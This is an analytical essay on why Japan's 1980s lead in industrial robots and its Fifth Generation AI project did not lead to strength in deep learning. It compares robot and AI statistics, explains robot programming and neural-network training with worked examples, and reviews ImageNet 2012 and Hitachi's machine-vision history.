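# Why Japan's early lead in industrial robotics did not become a lead in machine learning

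## The question and the technologies it compares

In the 1980s Japan built and used more industrial robots than any other country. *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets* (Hogge and Cutchin, 1983), a report for the US International Trade Commission, put Japan's share of the robots in use outside the Communist countries at about 64 percent in 1982. That year the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a programme to build parallel computers for logical inference, which soon became the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) project in the world. Thirty years later a different kind of AI, deep learning, became the dominant approach, and the leading systems came from the United States and later from China. How surprising this is depends partly on how closely these technologies are related.

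### Definitions

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine arm with several joints that does production work such as painting, assembly or, most familiarly, welding car bodies. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Industrial robots*, follows the international standard in defining one as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes of movement. Reprogrammability is the main criterion. IEEE's *Industrial robots*, a guide from the engineers' professional body, counts a machine as a robot if its owner can set it to a different part or process by changing the software, and excludes single-purpose transfer machines. Japanese usage in the early 1980s was looser and included hand-operated manipulators and machines with one fixed sequence of movements. Hogge and Cutchin left both out, so their 64 percent already excludes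 them. None of these definitions requires a robot to perceive anything or to improve with practice, and most robots of the period only repeated programmed movements.

Symbolic AI is artificial intelligence built from facts and rules that people write down. Tax software works similarly. Specialists enter the conditions for each allowance, and the program checks them. In the 1980s the main commercial form of symbolic AI was the expert system, a program containing the working rules of a human specialist such as a chemist or a physician. The Fifth Generation project belonged to this tradition and chose logic programming as its tool. In logic programming, a program is a set of logical statements, and running it means drawing inferences from them.

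In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a procedure that fits the software to them, instead of writing out the behaviour. An email spam filter, for instance, uses messages that users have marked as junk to learn which words and senders tend to go with junk. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units, each of which adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the output fits the examples. Phones use such networks to recognise their owners' faces. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a very large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next.

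The forecasts of the 1980s were mostly about symbolic AI, whereas Japan failed to lead in deep learning after 2012. Even if Japan had met every target it set in 1982, it might still have been badly placed thirty years later.

### Why people expected Japan to lead in AI

Much of the expectation came from Japan's record in other industries. Schlossstein (1983), in *Fifth Generation (Book Review)*, written for the Dallas Morning News, listed cars, steel, television sets, video recorders and memory chips, then added AI as another field where Japan already led. The institute running the Fifth Generation project was then little more than a year old. The computer scientist Brian Gaines made a more sober argument in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, writing that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its plans for high technology credible.

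Chips seemed the closest precedent. Japanese companies had bought the basic semiconductor technology abroad and then concentrated on cost and quality. In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought seven of these competing companies into a research consortium with its own laboratory and the national telephone company. In *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1985) put the cost at $150 million from government and $200 million from industry over four years, and credited the effort with the world's first 64K memory chip. The Fifth Generation project looked similar. MITI sponsored it, and eight electronics companies backed the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran it.

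Gaines also saw a commercial link between chips and AI. In 1984 the world produced about 25 chips per person, and manufacturing capacity was growing faster than professional users could absorb it. Only consumers could take up the surplus, and most of them could not operate a computer. Machines that understood speech, handwriting and ordinary language would remove that obstacle. On this account, a chip-making country had good reason to want AI, but that motive was not evidence that it would succeed.

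Robots came into the argument mainly as a use for AI. *Introduction to the fifth generation* records that MITI announced the new computers in October 1981 alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The Office of Technology Assessment listed robotics among the areas in which the computer project was meant to move Japan into the lead. Few people spelled out the further claim that a country would learn to build intelligent software from having factories full of robots.

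The fullest case for a Japanese lead was *The fifth generation* (1984), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They compared AI with the car in 1890. AI machines existed but were hand-built and awkward to use, and Japan proposed to do for them what Henry Ford had done for the inventions of Benz and Daimler. If the comparison held, the science was largely in place and the remaining work was engineering and mass production, at which Japanese companies excelled. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that a country with few natural resources and a well-educated population had every incentive to make knowledge its chief product.

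John McCarthy, an American AI researcher, thought that the comparison failed at the crucial point. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he agreed that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed, but he argued that common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He also doubted that engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were the right people for it. McCarthy noticed, too, that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to press their own governments to act. This is a reason to discount some of the bolder forecasts, including Feigenbaum and McCorduck's, since their article ends by urging the United States to adopt its own plan.

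Opinion in the 1980s was divided on whether Japan would lead in software, and the many people who did not expect it to were proved right. Chris Miller, in an essay for the speakers' agency WWSG, uses sources from the decade to show that observers credited Japan with better hardware and the United States with better software and AI. When General Motors and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc set up a joint venture in 1982, Fanuc's chief executive proposed the same division of labour. The Office of Technology Assessment was also guarded about Japanese research. It cited a list of fifteen basic discoveries in computing and genetics, compiled by Japan's own Science and Technology Agency, that credited two to Japan and nine to the United States. It found that Japanese companies were strong in software for controlling production but behind the Americans in software for computer-aided design.

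### Chronology

The industrial robot was an American invention. George Devol had the idea in 1954, and he and the entrepreneur Joseph Engelberger founded Unimation to make it, according to Kawasaki Robotics. Kawasaki took a licence from Unimation in October 1968 and finished its first robot in 1969. Kawasaki Robotics' *50th Anniversary* gives the price as 12 million yen, or 400 months of a new graduate's starting pay. Car makers bought it anyway because they could not find enough welders. Kawasaki took nine years to sell its first 500 robots and two more to reach 1,000, in May 1980.

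Japanese factories installed robots in large numbers through the 1980s. But according to the Computer History Museum, few of the US companies that entered the robot business in the 1970s survived.

The Fifth Generation project ran over much the same years. MITI announced it in October 1981, ICOT opened on 14 April 1982 with about forty researchers, and the work ended in 1993. By 1989 ICOT had a machine to show in the United States. *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that experts admired the machine, although it advanced AI less than people had anticipated.

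Tokyo share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and land prices soon afterwards. Both then collapsed, and many years of slow growth followed. The slump makes what came next harder to explain, because it squeezed company budgets of every kind and could make almost any earlier policy look like a failure.

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years deep learning was the standard method for images, speech and translation. Large language models reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Fifth Generation project ended nearly two decades before the 2012 contest, so any explanation that starts from the project has to include a reason its effects lasted that long.

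### Candidate explanations

Five explanations have some initial plausibility, and a sixth answer denies that there is much to explain.

- Robots and machine learning share little, so skill in building precise and reliable arms gives a country hardly any advantage in software that learns from data.
- The Japanese state backed the wrong approach, putting money and prestige into symbolic AI when the future lay with neural networks.
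- Japanese companies were organised for hardware, and their budgets and careers favoured better machines over better software.
- Japan had too few software specialists, whatever its companies and ministries wanted to do.
- The data that deep learning feeds on lay elsewhere, above all with American internet companies.
- Most countries failed to lead in deep learning, and Japan's failure needs no special explanation.

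Several of these answers could be true together, and some may cause others. Companies organised for hardware, for example, would hire fewer software specialists, which would give students less reason to train in software. The last answer is the null hypothesis, the one to keep unless there is evidence against it. If only one or two countries lead, every other industrial country lacks a lead, including those that never had a Fifth Generation project or a large robot industry, so a feature peculiar to Japan cannot explain a result that Japan shares with nearly all of them.

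Comparison can also weaken an explanation that looks strong inside one country. MITI has been accused of backing the wrong approach, but the American government was also betting heavily on symbolic AI. In October 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out its own ten-year programme, with an estimated cost of about $600 million for the first five years. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) listed expert systems first among the advances to exploit, and it promised machines that could see, understand speech and plan. If the bet on symbolic AI hurt Japan more than the United States, some other difference must explain why, such as what other research each country was doing at the time.

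### What one national case can and cannot show

Japan had the robots, the chips, the consumer electronics and a government programme but did not go on to lead in deep learning, so these assets do not guarantee a lead. *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a Commerce Department study by the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), describes the United States after the 1980s as "nearly out of the industrial robot business". American companies still led in deep learning, so a strong robot industry is not a precondition either.

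Deciding which of Japan's circumstances mattered most is much harder. If all five proposed causes were present, they occurred together in one country with one outcome, and nobody can observe what would have happened if MITI had funded neural networks in the 1980s. Any ranking of the causes based only on the national outcome is therefore guesswork.

Japan's companies, laboratories and industries did not all fare alike, so comparing them can help test possible causes. If a shortage of specialists held companies back, those that managed to hire them should have done better than similar companies that did not. If the Fifth Generation project drew people away from neural networks, publication records should show researchers changing fields. Dates can also rule out causes. The collapse of asset prices cannot have caused Japan's weakness in basic research, because the Office of Technology Assessment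 described that weakness in 1985, years before the boom ended.

The question also has a selection problem. People study Japan because the outcome surprised them, and that surprise came largely from forecasts that McCarthy, for one, doubted when they appeared. Someone asking in 1982 which industrial country would lead in AI thirty years later might not have singled Japan out.

Drawing lessons for other governments requires still more care. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that countries define and count research and its products differently, and that a policy that works in one country may fail in another because of cultural and institutional differences. By the same reasoning, a policy that failed in Japan might have done better in a country with different universities and companies.

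## Counting robots and counting AI systems

Japan led the world in industrial robots from the early 1980s until about 2013. No available count of AI work puts Japan first at any date. Both kinds of count have gaps, and in the 1980s the robot figures also depended heavily on the definition of a robot.

### The robot lead under a stricter definition

Early Japanese statistics made the lead look larger than it was because they also counted hand-operated and fixed-sequence machines as robots. A factory with ten hand-steered loading arms and two programmable welding arms had twelve robots by that definition, but only two by the stricter definition that excludes such machines. Hogge and Cutchin's figure of 64 percent for 1982 already uses the stricter definition. Excluding these machines substantially lowers the number of Japanese robots but leaves Japan well ahead.

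Even under the stricter definition, every reprogrammable arm counts as one robot, however simple. A 1983 US government report, quoted in Chris Miller's essay for WWSG, described Japanese robots as cheaper and less sophisticated than American ones. Japanese manufacturers had developed many of them for a narrow range of jobs in their own factories and only later sold them abroad. The early American models were complex and expensive and needed frequent maintenance. The few US companies selling robots therefore found it cheaper to import a basic arm and add the software, cameras and grippers themselves.

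The 64 percent figure is good evidence that Japanese factories used more robots than factories in any other country. It is much weaker evidence about who had the more advanced technology, particularly because software made up 60 percent of the cost of developing a robot, according to Miller.

### Robots in use and new installations

China has been the largest market for new robots since 2013, according to Müller (2025), *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, which summarizes the IFR's annual statistics. At the end of 2024 Japan had 450,530 robots in use, about 10 percent of the world's 4.66 million, while China had 2.03 million, or 43 percent. China's stock had grown by 21 percent a year since 2019, which implies that it already had nearly 800,000 robots in 2019, far more than Japan had five years later. Japan's 1982 share left out the Communist countries, including China,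 so it is not strictly comparable with the 10 percent, but the omission does not explain so large a fall.

Japan's position weakened again in 2025. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), Japanese factories installed 36,219 robots that year, 19 percent fewer than in 2024 and about 6 percent of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500, overtaking Japan for second place, and China installed 354,000. The IFR expects slight growth in Japanese demand but no major recovery soon.

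Japan's own robot association is more optimistic. M Report's *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the association's forecast as a 16.7 percent rise in orders for the year, and attributes much of the improvement to electronics companies making AI-related products. The two forecasts can both be right, because orders can include robots for export, whereas the IFR's figure covers only robots installed in Japan.

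Yearly installations are the most reliable of these numbers. The IFR (2025) collects them from nearly all robot suppliers, either directly or through national associations. The stock is an estimate, since it also depends on how long factories keep their machines.

### Robot density

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, adjusts for the size of a country's workforce. The consultancy McKinsey reports in *Japan's $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* that Japan fell from first place on this measure in 2009 to fifth in 2024. Scheuter (2025), in *Foreword*, gives the 2024 ranking as the International Federation of Robotics first published it: South Korea 1,220, Singapore 818, China 567, Germany 449 and Japan 446.

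The IFR later cut China's robot density from 567 to 166. The IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas* attributes the change to updated employment data from China's statistics bureau. The number of robots was the same, but the manufacturing workforce implied by the density rose from about 36 million to about 122 million. The revision dropped China to 22nd place and moved Japan up to fourth.

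Japan is still one of the most automated countries, well ahead of the United States, which has a robot density of 307, but it no longer leads. IFR's newest ranking, *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), puts those three countries at the top.

### Robot production

Japan makes many more robots than it installs, so its lead lasted longest in production. McKinsey puts Japan's share of world production at 54 percent in 2015 and 29 percent in 2024, but press reports citing the IFR put the 2024 share at 38 percent. If the world produced about as many robots in 2024 as the 542,076 it installed, a 29 percent share is roughly 157,000 robots and a 38 percent share is roughly 206,000, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

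The 38 percent figure may come from an older year. A share that fell steadily from 54 to 29 percent would have passed 38 percent in about 2021, and journalists often repeat the last figure they can find. Differences in coverage could also explain it. The IFR lists production for selected countries only, so anyone calculating a world share has to estimate the other countries' output or leave it out, and leaving it out raises Japan's share. A robot that a Japanese company builds in China can also count as either country's. The older year is the simplest explanation, but it remains a guess without the date and method behind the 38 percent, so "about a third" is safer than either number.

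On any of these figures, Japan's share has fallen sharply since 2015, but its output has probably risen slightly. The regional totals in Müller add up to about 249,000 installations worldwide in 2015, and Japan's 54 percent share of that is about 134,000 robots. McKinsey's share for 2024 implies about 157,000. Output in the rest of the world, above all China, seems to have grown much more. In 2025 Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 robots in their home market alone.

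### Notable models and highly cited papers

AI has no natural unit to count, as robotics has with the robot arm. The nearest equivalent is the "notable model", a system that the research group Epoch AI has selected for its state-of-the-art results, historical importance or many citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, uses Epoch AI's list to compare countries. In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each.

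Japan does not appear in that comparison, but it may have produced a few of the year's models. Stanford HAI shows only selected places, and their totals add up to 89, while the full list for the year has 95 models. Over the longer period from 2014 to 2025, none of the twenty organisations with the most notable models was Japanese, even though the last of the twenty had only ten.

Epoch AI chooses the models on its list by hand and does not try to count every model. A network that inspects welds in a car plant could be valuable to its owner but have little chance of being included. Epoch AI also assigns each model to the countries where its authors' institutions are, so a model by a Japanese researcher at a laboratory in California counts toward the American total.

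In robotics, this rule can leave out a lot. Miller recounts that two Japanese scientists, Haruhiko Asada and Takeo Kanade, did most of the work on the first experimental direct-drive robot arm, in which motors turn the joints without gears. They built it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1981, so by institution it was an American invention. The Californian company Adept sold the first commercial version in 1984. In 1986 the Japanese company NSK bought the business that made Adept's motors and moved production to Japan.

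It is hard to tell how many Japanese AI researchers are missing from the national totals in this way. Stanford HAI finds no net movement of leading AI authors and inventors into or out of Japan in 2025, but large and equal numbers could have moved in each direction, and the figure leaves out those who emigrated years earlier.

Counts of highly cited papers show a similar pattern. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China. Stanford HAI lists ten places, the lowest with four papers, and Japan is not among them. The list again covers only selected places, and a hundred papers are a tiny part of the field. The figures for all AI publications are even less useful for assessing Japan. Stanford HAI includes Japan in a "rest of the world" group that has 17 percent of the total, cannot assign a country to another 39 percent, and counts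 only publications in English, which leaves out work that Japanese engineers published in Japanese.

### Patents, investment and compute

Japan does much better on patents. In 2024 it had 4.30 new AI patents per 100,000 people, close to the 4.68 in the United States and more than three times the 1.30 in Germany. Japan also accounts for 6.9 percent of the citations that later patents made to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, more than all of Europe but far less than the United States, which accounts for 52 percent.

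These figures need some discounting because patent rules differ between countries and inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. Stanford HAI describes the influence of Japanese AI patents as early but narrow, and about a third of them have never been cited, compared with a fifth of American ones. A patent can also protect a modest use of AI in a camera or a machine tool. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that Japanese companies ignored AI. They are more consistent with companies putting AI into products and rarely building leading general systems.

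Japan looks weakest in private investment. Its AI companies raised $7.0 billion between 2013 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, compared with $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China. Companies in Sweden, which has less than a tenth of Japan's population, raised $8.2 billion. Investors funded 444 new AI companies in Japan over the period, not far below Germany's 486, so Japan was not especially short of start-ups. But investment per newly funded company was about $16 million in Japan, $35 million in Germany and $85 million in the United States.

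The measure probably understates AI investment in Japan more than in most countries. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) covers privately held companies that raised more than $1.5 million. It leaves out publicly traded companies and what any company spends on its own research, but large listed companies such as Toyota, Hitachi and NEC do much of Japan's industrial research. Japanese money can also fund American AI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a partner in Stargate, the data-centre project that it announced with OpenAI and Oracle at a cost of $100 billion to $500 billion. China's total omits the estimated $184 billion that state-backed funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

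The available figures do not show Japan's share of the world's AI computing capacity. Stanford HAI breaks that capacity down by chip designer, with Nvidia supplying over 60 percent and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei most of the remainder. None of these companies is Japanese. The leading makers of the fast memory used with these chips are South Korean and American, although Japan was once strong in memory chips. The closest figure by location is the number of data centres. Japan has 222, the tenth-highest total, but that figure counts a small server hall the same as a giant campus and includes centres that do no AI work.

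### Robots and AI on one scale

The last column gives each Japanese figure as a percentage of the American one, so robots and AI can be compared on the same scale. Japan has a little over a third as many people as the United States, so a value of about 36 means the two countries are equal per person.

| Measure | Japan | United States | Japan per 100 in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, 2024 | 450,530 | about 392,000 | 115 | Müller; Scheuter |
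| Robots installed, 2025 | 36,219 | about 38,500 | 94 | IFR |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | about 5,300 | about 15,900 | 33 | Stanford HAI |
| Data centres, 2025 | 222 | 5,427 | 4 | Stanford HAI |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 56 | 1,953 | 3 | Stanford HAI |
| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 6,280 | 220,520 | 3 | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $1.1 billion | $286 billion | 0.4 | Stanford HAI |

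Per person, Japan is far ahead of the United States in robots, about level in AI patents and far behind on the other measures. The count of authors and inventors is the least reliable of these. It is even lower for South Korea than for Japan, although South Korea produced five notable models in 2025 and has the most AI patents per person in the world, so the count probably misses many people in East Asia.

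The evidence does not show a year in which Japan's records in robotics and AI diverged. Japan's share of robots was very high in 1982 and has fallen steeply since China became the largest market in 2013. Its AI record has no such peak. Stanford HAI's count of notable models begins in 2003, and the United States produced the most over the whole period, followed by China. Nobody kept comparable counts in the 1980s, so the evidence from that decade consists of judgements, which mostly favoured the United States in software and basic research. Japan's position was therefore weaker in AI than in robots from the start. The gap has narrowed in recent years because Japan has lost so much ground in robots.

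Japan has fallen further behind the United States in AI funding. American AI companies raised about 80 times as much private money as Japanese ones between 2013 and 2024, and about 257 times as much in 2025. The ratio of Chinese to Japanese funding fell from about 20 to 11, but that comparison is doubtful because the figures leave out state funds.

Japan never had a lead in AI, so an explanation needs to show why the robot industry and the Fifth Generation project did not produce one. Japan's lack of a lead in models may not need a special explanation, since Britain, France and Canada produced only one notable model each in 2025. Its tiny share of private AI investment is more unusual for a rich country of its size, and the fact that most countries do not lead in AI cannot explain it.

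## Engineering evidence: how factory robots and learning systems differ

The robot industry may have failed to produce a lead in AI because robots and machine learning have little in common. Most of what companies learned by building robot arms did not help them train neural networks. But Japanese engineers also built machine vision systems, and a robotics laboratory in Tokyo came second in the contest that made deep learning famous.

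### Teaching and playback

In *Programmable Automation Technologies* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment divided a typical robot into a controller (a small computer), a manipulator (the arm and its motors), and an end-effector (the tool at the tip, such as a gripper or a welding gun). Workers usually programmed the robot by moving the arm through its path, by hand or with buttons, while the controller recorded the positions. Programming at a computer terminal was just coming into use.

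A welder at a factory in Beverly, Massachusetts, used a robot to attach reinforcing bars to steel frames. He clamped the first frame to a table, steered the arm to the start of a weld and pressed a button to store the position. He then stored the end of the weld and entered a command for a straight line between the two points. After he had done this for about a dozen welds, the robot repeated the whole path with its welding gun on. For each later frame, he only had to clamp the parts in the same place, start the robot and inspect the result.

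A dozen straight welds have 24 end points, so a program for an arm with six joints needs 144 joint angles and a few commands. The program could be this small because the welder had already decided where and how to weld.

### Calculating the joint angles

The controller can bring the arm back to a taught point using only the stored joint angles. To move the arm in a straight line between two points, it must also calculate the joint angles for many positions along the way.

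Take a flat arm with two links, an upper arm of 0.5 metres and a forearm of 0.4 metres, with the shoulder at the point (0, 0). The tip has to reach (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.6 metres across and 0.4 metres up. The squared distance from shoulder to target is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The shoulder, elbow and tip form a triangle whose three sides are now known, so the law of cosines gives the bend at the elbow:

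cos(elbow) = (0.52 − 0.5² − 0.4²) / (2 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.275, so the elbow bends by about 74 degrees.

The target lies 33.7 degrees above the horizontal as seen from the shoulder. With the elbow bent by 74 degrees, the tip lies 32.2 degrees above the line of the upper arm. The shoulder therefore turns by the difference, about 1.5 degrees, which leaves the upper arm almost level and the forearm pointing steeply upwards. The arm can also reach the target with its elbow bent the other way, so the program needs a rule for choosing between the two positions.

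The calculation uses only the lengths of the links and the position of the target. It needs no training examples, and repeating it would not improve the answer.

The motors must then turn the joints to those angles. Hogge and Cutchin describe the usual method, servo control, in which a device monitors the movement and corrects it until no deviation is left. Good mechanics matter a great deal. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that robots could return to the same position to within about 0.005 inches, or 0.13 millimetres. In the example above, an error of one hundredth of a degree at the shoulder would move the tip by that much.

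Robots were worse at reaching a calculated point than one they had been taught. Teaching a robot by guiding it through the motions largely avoided this weakness, because the arm only had to return to places it had already been.

### Fixed settings instead of perception

Most robots of the period could sense the positions of their own joints but nothing around them. If a frame in the Massachusetts factory had been half an inch out of place, the robot would have left a useless blob of metal beside the seam. If a clamp had been in the way, the robot would have tried to weld through it.

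Factories used accurate clamps to hold every car body in the same place, so the robot did not have to find it. A car maker could buy the clamps once and use them for thousands of identical bodies. Locating each body with a camera would have been much harder. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, ordinary changes in lighting, variations in shape and texture, and the loss of depth in a flat image made it extraordinarily difficult to program a computer to interpret video. Spot welding and spray painting, the best-known uses of robots, followed predictable paths and needed little sensing.

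Fitting a robot into a factory was still expensive. Hogge and Cutchin put installation costs in the United States at 175 to 500 percent of the robot's price. Knowing how to arrange the parts, tools and machines around the arm was therefore valuable, and Japanese manufacturers had practiced this extensively in their own plants. But arranging the workplace well also reduced how much the robot had to perceive.

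This way of working also produced little useful training data, even though Japan had the most robots in the world. A robot that makes the same weld 10,000 times generates 10,000 nearly identical records of its joint positions. Those records might help an engineer notice a worn gear, but they contain almost nothing about how to handle an unfamiliar part.

The basic design has lasted. In lecture slides from Lund University, Karlsson (2016) still described modern robot arms as position controlled and most other sensing as being at the research stage. Robot makers have since begun to train controllers on data.

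### Fitting a program to examples

A formula with a single weight is enough to show how training works. Suppose the formula is y = wx and there are two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The program has to find the weight w. For any value of w it predicts w for the first example and 2w for the second, so the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, is:

error = [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] / 2 = 2.5(w − 2)²

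Gradient descent lowers this error in small steps. Each step calculates the slope, which is how steeply the error rises or falls as w changes, then moves w downhill. Here the slope is 5(w − 2). With a step size of 0.1, each new value of w is the old value minus 0.1 times the slope.

At w = 0, the slope is −10, so w moves to 1. The slope there is −5, so w moves to 1.5, and the next step takes it to 1.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2. The error falls from 10 to 2.5, then to 0.625 and about 0.16.

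The answer here is obviously 2, but the same program would also work on examples whose pattern the programmer had not noticed. Given (1, 3) and (2, 6), its answer would move towards 3 without any change to the code. The robot's controller also gives new angles for a new target, but it uses a rule that an engineer wrote, whereas in machine learning the rule comes from the examples.

Servo control and gradient descent both reduce an error step by step. Servo control corrects the position of the robot's arm but doesn't change its stored program, so the robot has to make the same corrections each time it repeats the task. Gradient descent changes a model's weights, so the improvement remains after training ends.

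Training also involves more trial and error. In the example, a step size of 0.5 would move w from 0 to 5, then to −2.5, and further from 2 with each step. For this single weight, a programmer can calculate that the step size must be below 0.4. For a network with millions of weights, programmers mostly find workable settings by trying them.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images in over 20,000 categories. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) attributes much of the contest's influence to its common training and test images, which made different methods directly comparable. For each test image a program could make five guesses, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2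 percent.

In the ImageNet (2012) results, the University of Toronto's winning network had an error rate of 15.3 percent. A team from the University of Tokyo came second with 26.2 percent. The next two groups, one from Oxford and the other a collaboration between Xerox and the French institute INRIA, were within one percentage point of Tokyo.

The Toronto network had 60 million weights. It took in the raw colour values of an image's pixels, and training determined which features each layer picked out. The team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors, chips that were designed to draw computer graphics and can do many simple calculations at once.

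The Tokyo system also learned from data, but people had designed much of it. Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues (2012), in *Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features*, set out the steps:

1. Programs described small patches of each image with four existing measures of features such as edges, texture and colour.
2. A statistical method turned each of the four descriptions into a list of 262,144 numbers.
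3. For each description, the team trained a classifier that multiplied those numbers by weights and added them up to give every category a score.
4. The system combined the four sets of scores and chose the five best categories.

The Tokyo classifiers had one weight for each combination of number and category, or about a billion in all. This was far more than the Toronto network had, so size does not explain the result. The Toronto network learned its own features through several layers, whereas the Tokyo system learned only how to weigh features that people had chosen.

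The gap was not mainly due to data either. Both teams had the contest's images. The Toronto team's best entry also used extra ImageNet pictures, but without them its error rate was still 16.4 percent. The extra pictures account for about one percentage point of the team's 11-point lead.

The Tokyo team also had enough computing power and software. It ran 124 processor cores for about two weeks and used code published by other groups, including INRIA. It was willing to experiment at short notice, and started work on one of its image descriptions a week before the deadline. Its disadvantage was in the method and in the programming needed to run that method efficiently on graphics processors.

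Other researchers soon adopted the winning approach. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a review of the contest, describes 2012 as a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person.

### What each technology required

The table compares the main assets of a successful robot maker with the main requirements of deep learning in 2012.

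| Asset | Use in a factory robot of the 1980s | Use in training a deep network in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise gears and rigid arms | Return the tool to the same point | None |
| Motors with feedback | Keep the arm on its path | None |
| Reliability, spare parts and servicing | Keep the production line running | Little |
| Knowledge of customers' processes | Shows where to put the robot and the parts | Little in research, more in later industrial uses |
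| Large sets of labelled examples | None | Determine what the network learns |
| Graphics processors | None | Make training fast enough |
| Openly published software | Little | Lets teams build on each other's methods |
| Programmers who run many experiments | Little | Find designs and settings that work |

Robot buyers valued the assets listed in the upper half of the table. In Hogge and Cutchin's survey of American purchasers, those who had bought foreign robots most often cited lower price, followed by design, while those who had bought American robots most often cited spare parts and servicing. Hogge and Cutchin asked only about a fixed list of reasons, so their survey could not have revealed a demand for robots that learned. But these companies had little reason to pay for learning when the work was repetitive and the parts were always in the same place.

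The difference also affected how engineers thought about robots. A Japanese researcher quoted in Chris Miller's essay for WWSG said that Americans saw a robot as a computer attached to a mechanism, while the Japanese saw it as "a mechanism attached to a computer". This summarizes the robot business well but is too sweeping as a description of Japanese engineering, because many of Japan's largest robot makers were electrical and electronics companies, and some of them also made computers and did research on vision.

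### Machine vision in Japanese factories

Hitachi started work on machine vision in 1964, when it tried to automate the wiring of transistors. *Evolution of Real-time Image Processing in Practical Applications* (Ejiri, Miyatake and colleagues, 2000), an account by Hitachi's own engineers, reports that the first system found the transistor chip's position about 95 percent of the time. This rate was too low to replace human workers, and Hitachi gave up after two years.

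Hitachi's next attempt was more ambitious. *Intelligent Robot*, by Ejiri, Uno and colleagues, describes a robot the company showed in 1970 that could read an assembly drawing, recognise blocks lying in any position on a table and plan how to build the object in the drawing. It planned by working out how to take the finished object apart and then reversing the order. Recognising loose blocks is an easier version of bin picking, in which a robot has to take parts from a jumbled pile where they overlap and hide one another. By Hitachi's count, its laboratory was one of six centres in the world for research on perception and planning in the early 1970s, and two of the six were Japanese.

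The engineers later called the robot an expensive toy. It processed images far too slowly for a factory, so they turned to special circuits that could do a few simple operations very fast. In 1972 they used these circuits to find defects in printed circuit boards and to guide a robot that tightened bolts on moving moulds for concrete piles.

A year later they had a working system for transistors. It converted the camera image into black and white dots, and a circuit compared areas of 12 by 12 dots with stored patterns. The system used the positions of the matches to locate the electrodes and guide a machine that attached fine gold wires to them. *Transistor Assembly System*, by Ejiri, Miyatake and colleagues, reports that the chips were about half a millimetre wide and that one computer could control up to 50 assembly machines.

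This was an impressive solution to a narrow problem. The engineers knew which chip would appear in front of the camera and roughly where it would lie, so they could choose the patterns themselves and did not need a program that learned to recognise thousands of different objects. Special circuits also made sense while computers were slow and memory was expensive. In the mid-1980s the engineers estimated that the largest supercomputer would need at least a month to inspect one silicon wafer, whereas their own hardware took less than an hour.

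Other Japanese organisations besides Hitachi were doing this kind of work. Yachida and Tsuji (1980) wrote in *Industrial Computer Vision in Japan* that Japanese research on pattern analysis and machine intelligence had concentrated on industrial applications and that factories already used several successful vision systems. Some of the technology also moved beyond factories. Hitachi built a banknote recognition system in 1976 and, in 1997, mail-sorting machines that could read handwritten Japanese addresses.

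Factories judged vision systems by a much stricter standard than research contests did. Hitachi had abandoned a system that failed on one chip in twenty. The 2012 Toronto network failed on about one image in seven, even with five guesses per image. The tasks were very different, so the two error rates don't show which system was better, but they suggest why a manufacturer might have seen little immediate use in a result that astonished researchers.

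### Humanoids and the Tokyo team

Japanese universities and companies also built humanoid robots, which had to cope with more varied surroundings than a welding arm. Yoshida (2021), in *Humanoid Robots*, traces this work from Waseda University's WABOT-1 to Honda's P2, a 210-kilogram machine that could walk, climb stairs and push a cart. The P2 shocked many researchers and encouraged them to take humanoids more seriously. A person steered it by wireless remote control. Its great achievement was balance and movement, but a robot can walk well without being able to recognise what is in front of it.

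Honda's better-known Asimo followed in 2000. *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*, published by IEEE's robotics society, describes the early humanoids as extremely expensive, impractical machines that remained publicity tools for other products. Too few were in use to produce data on the scale of ImageNet.

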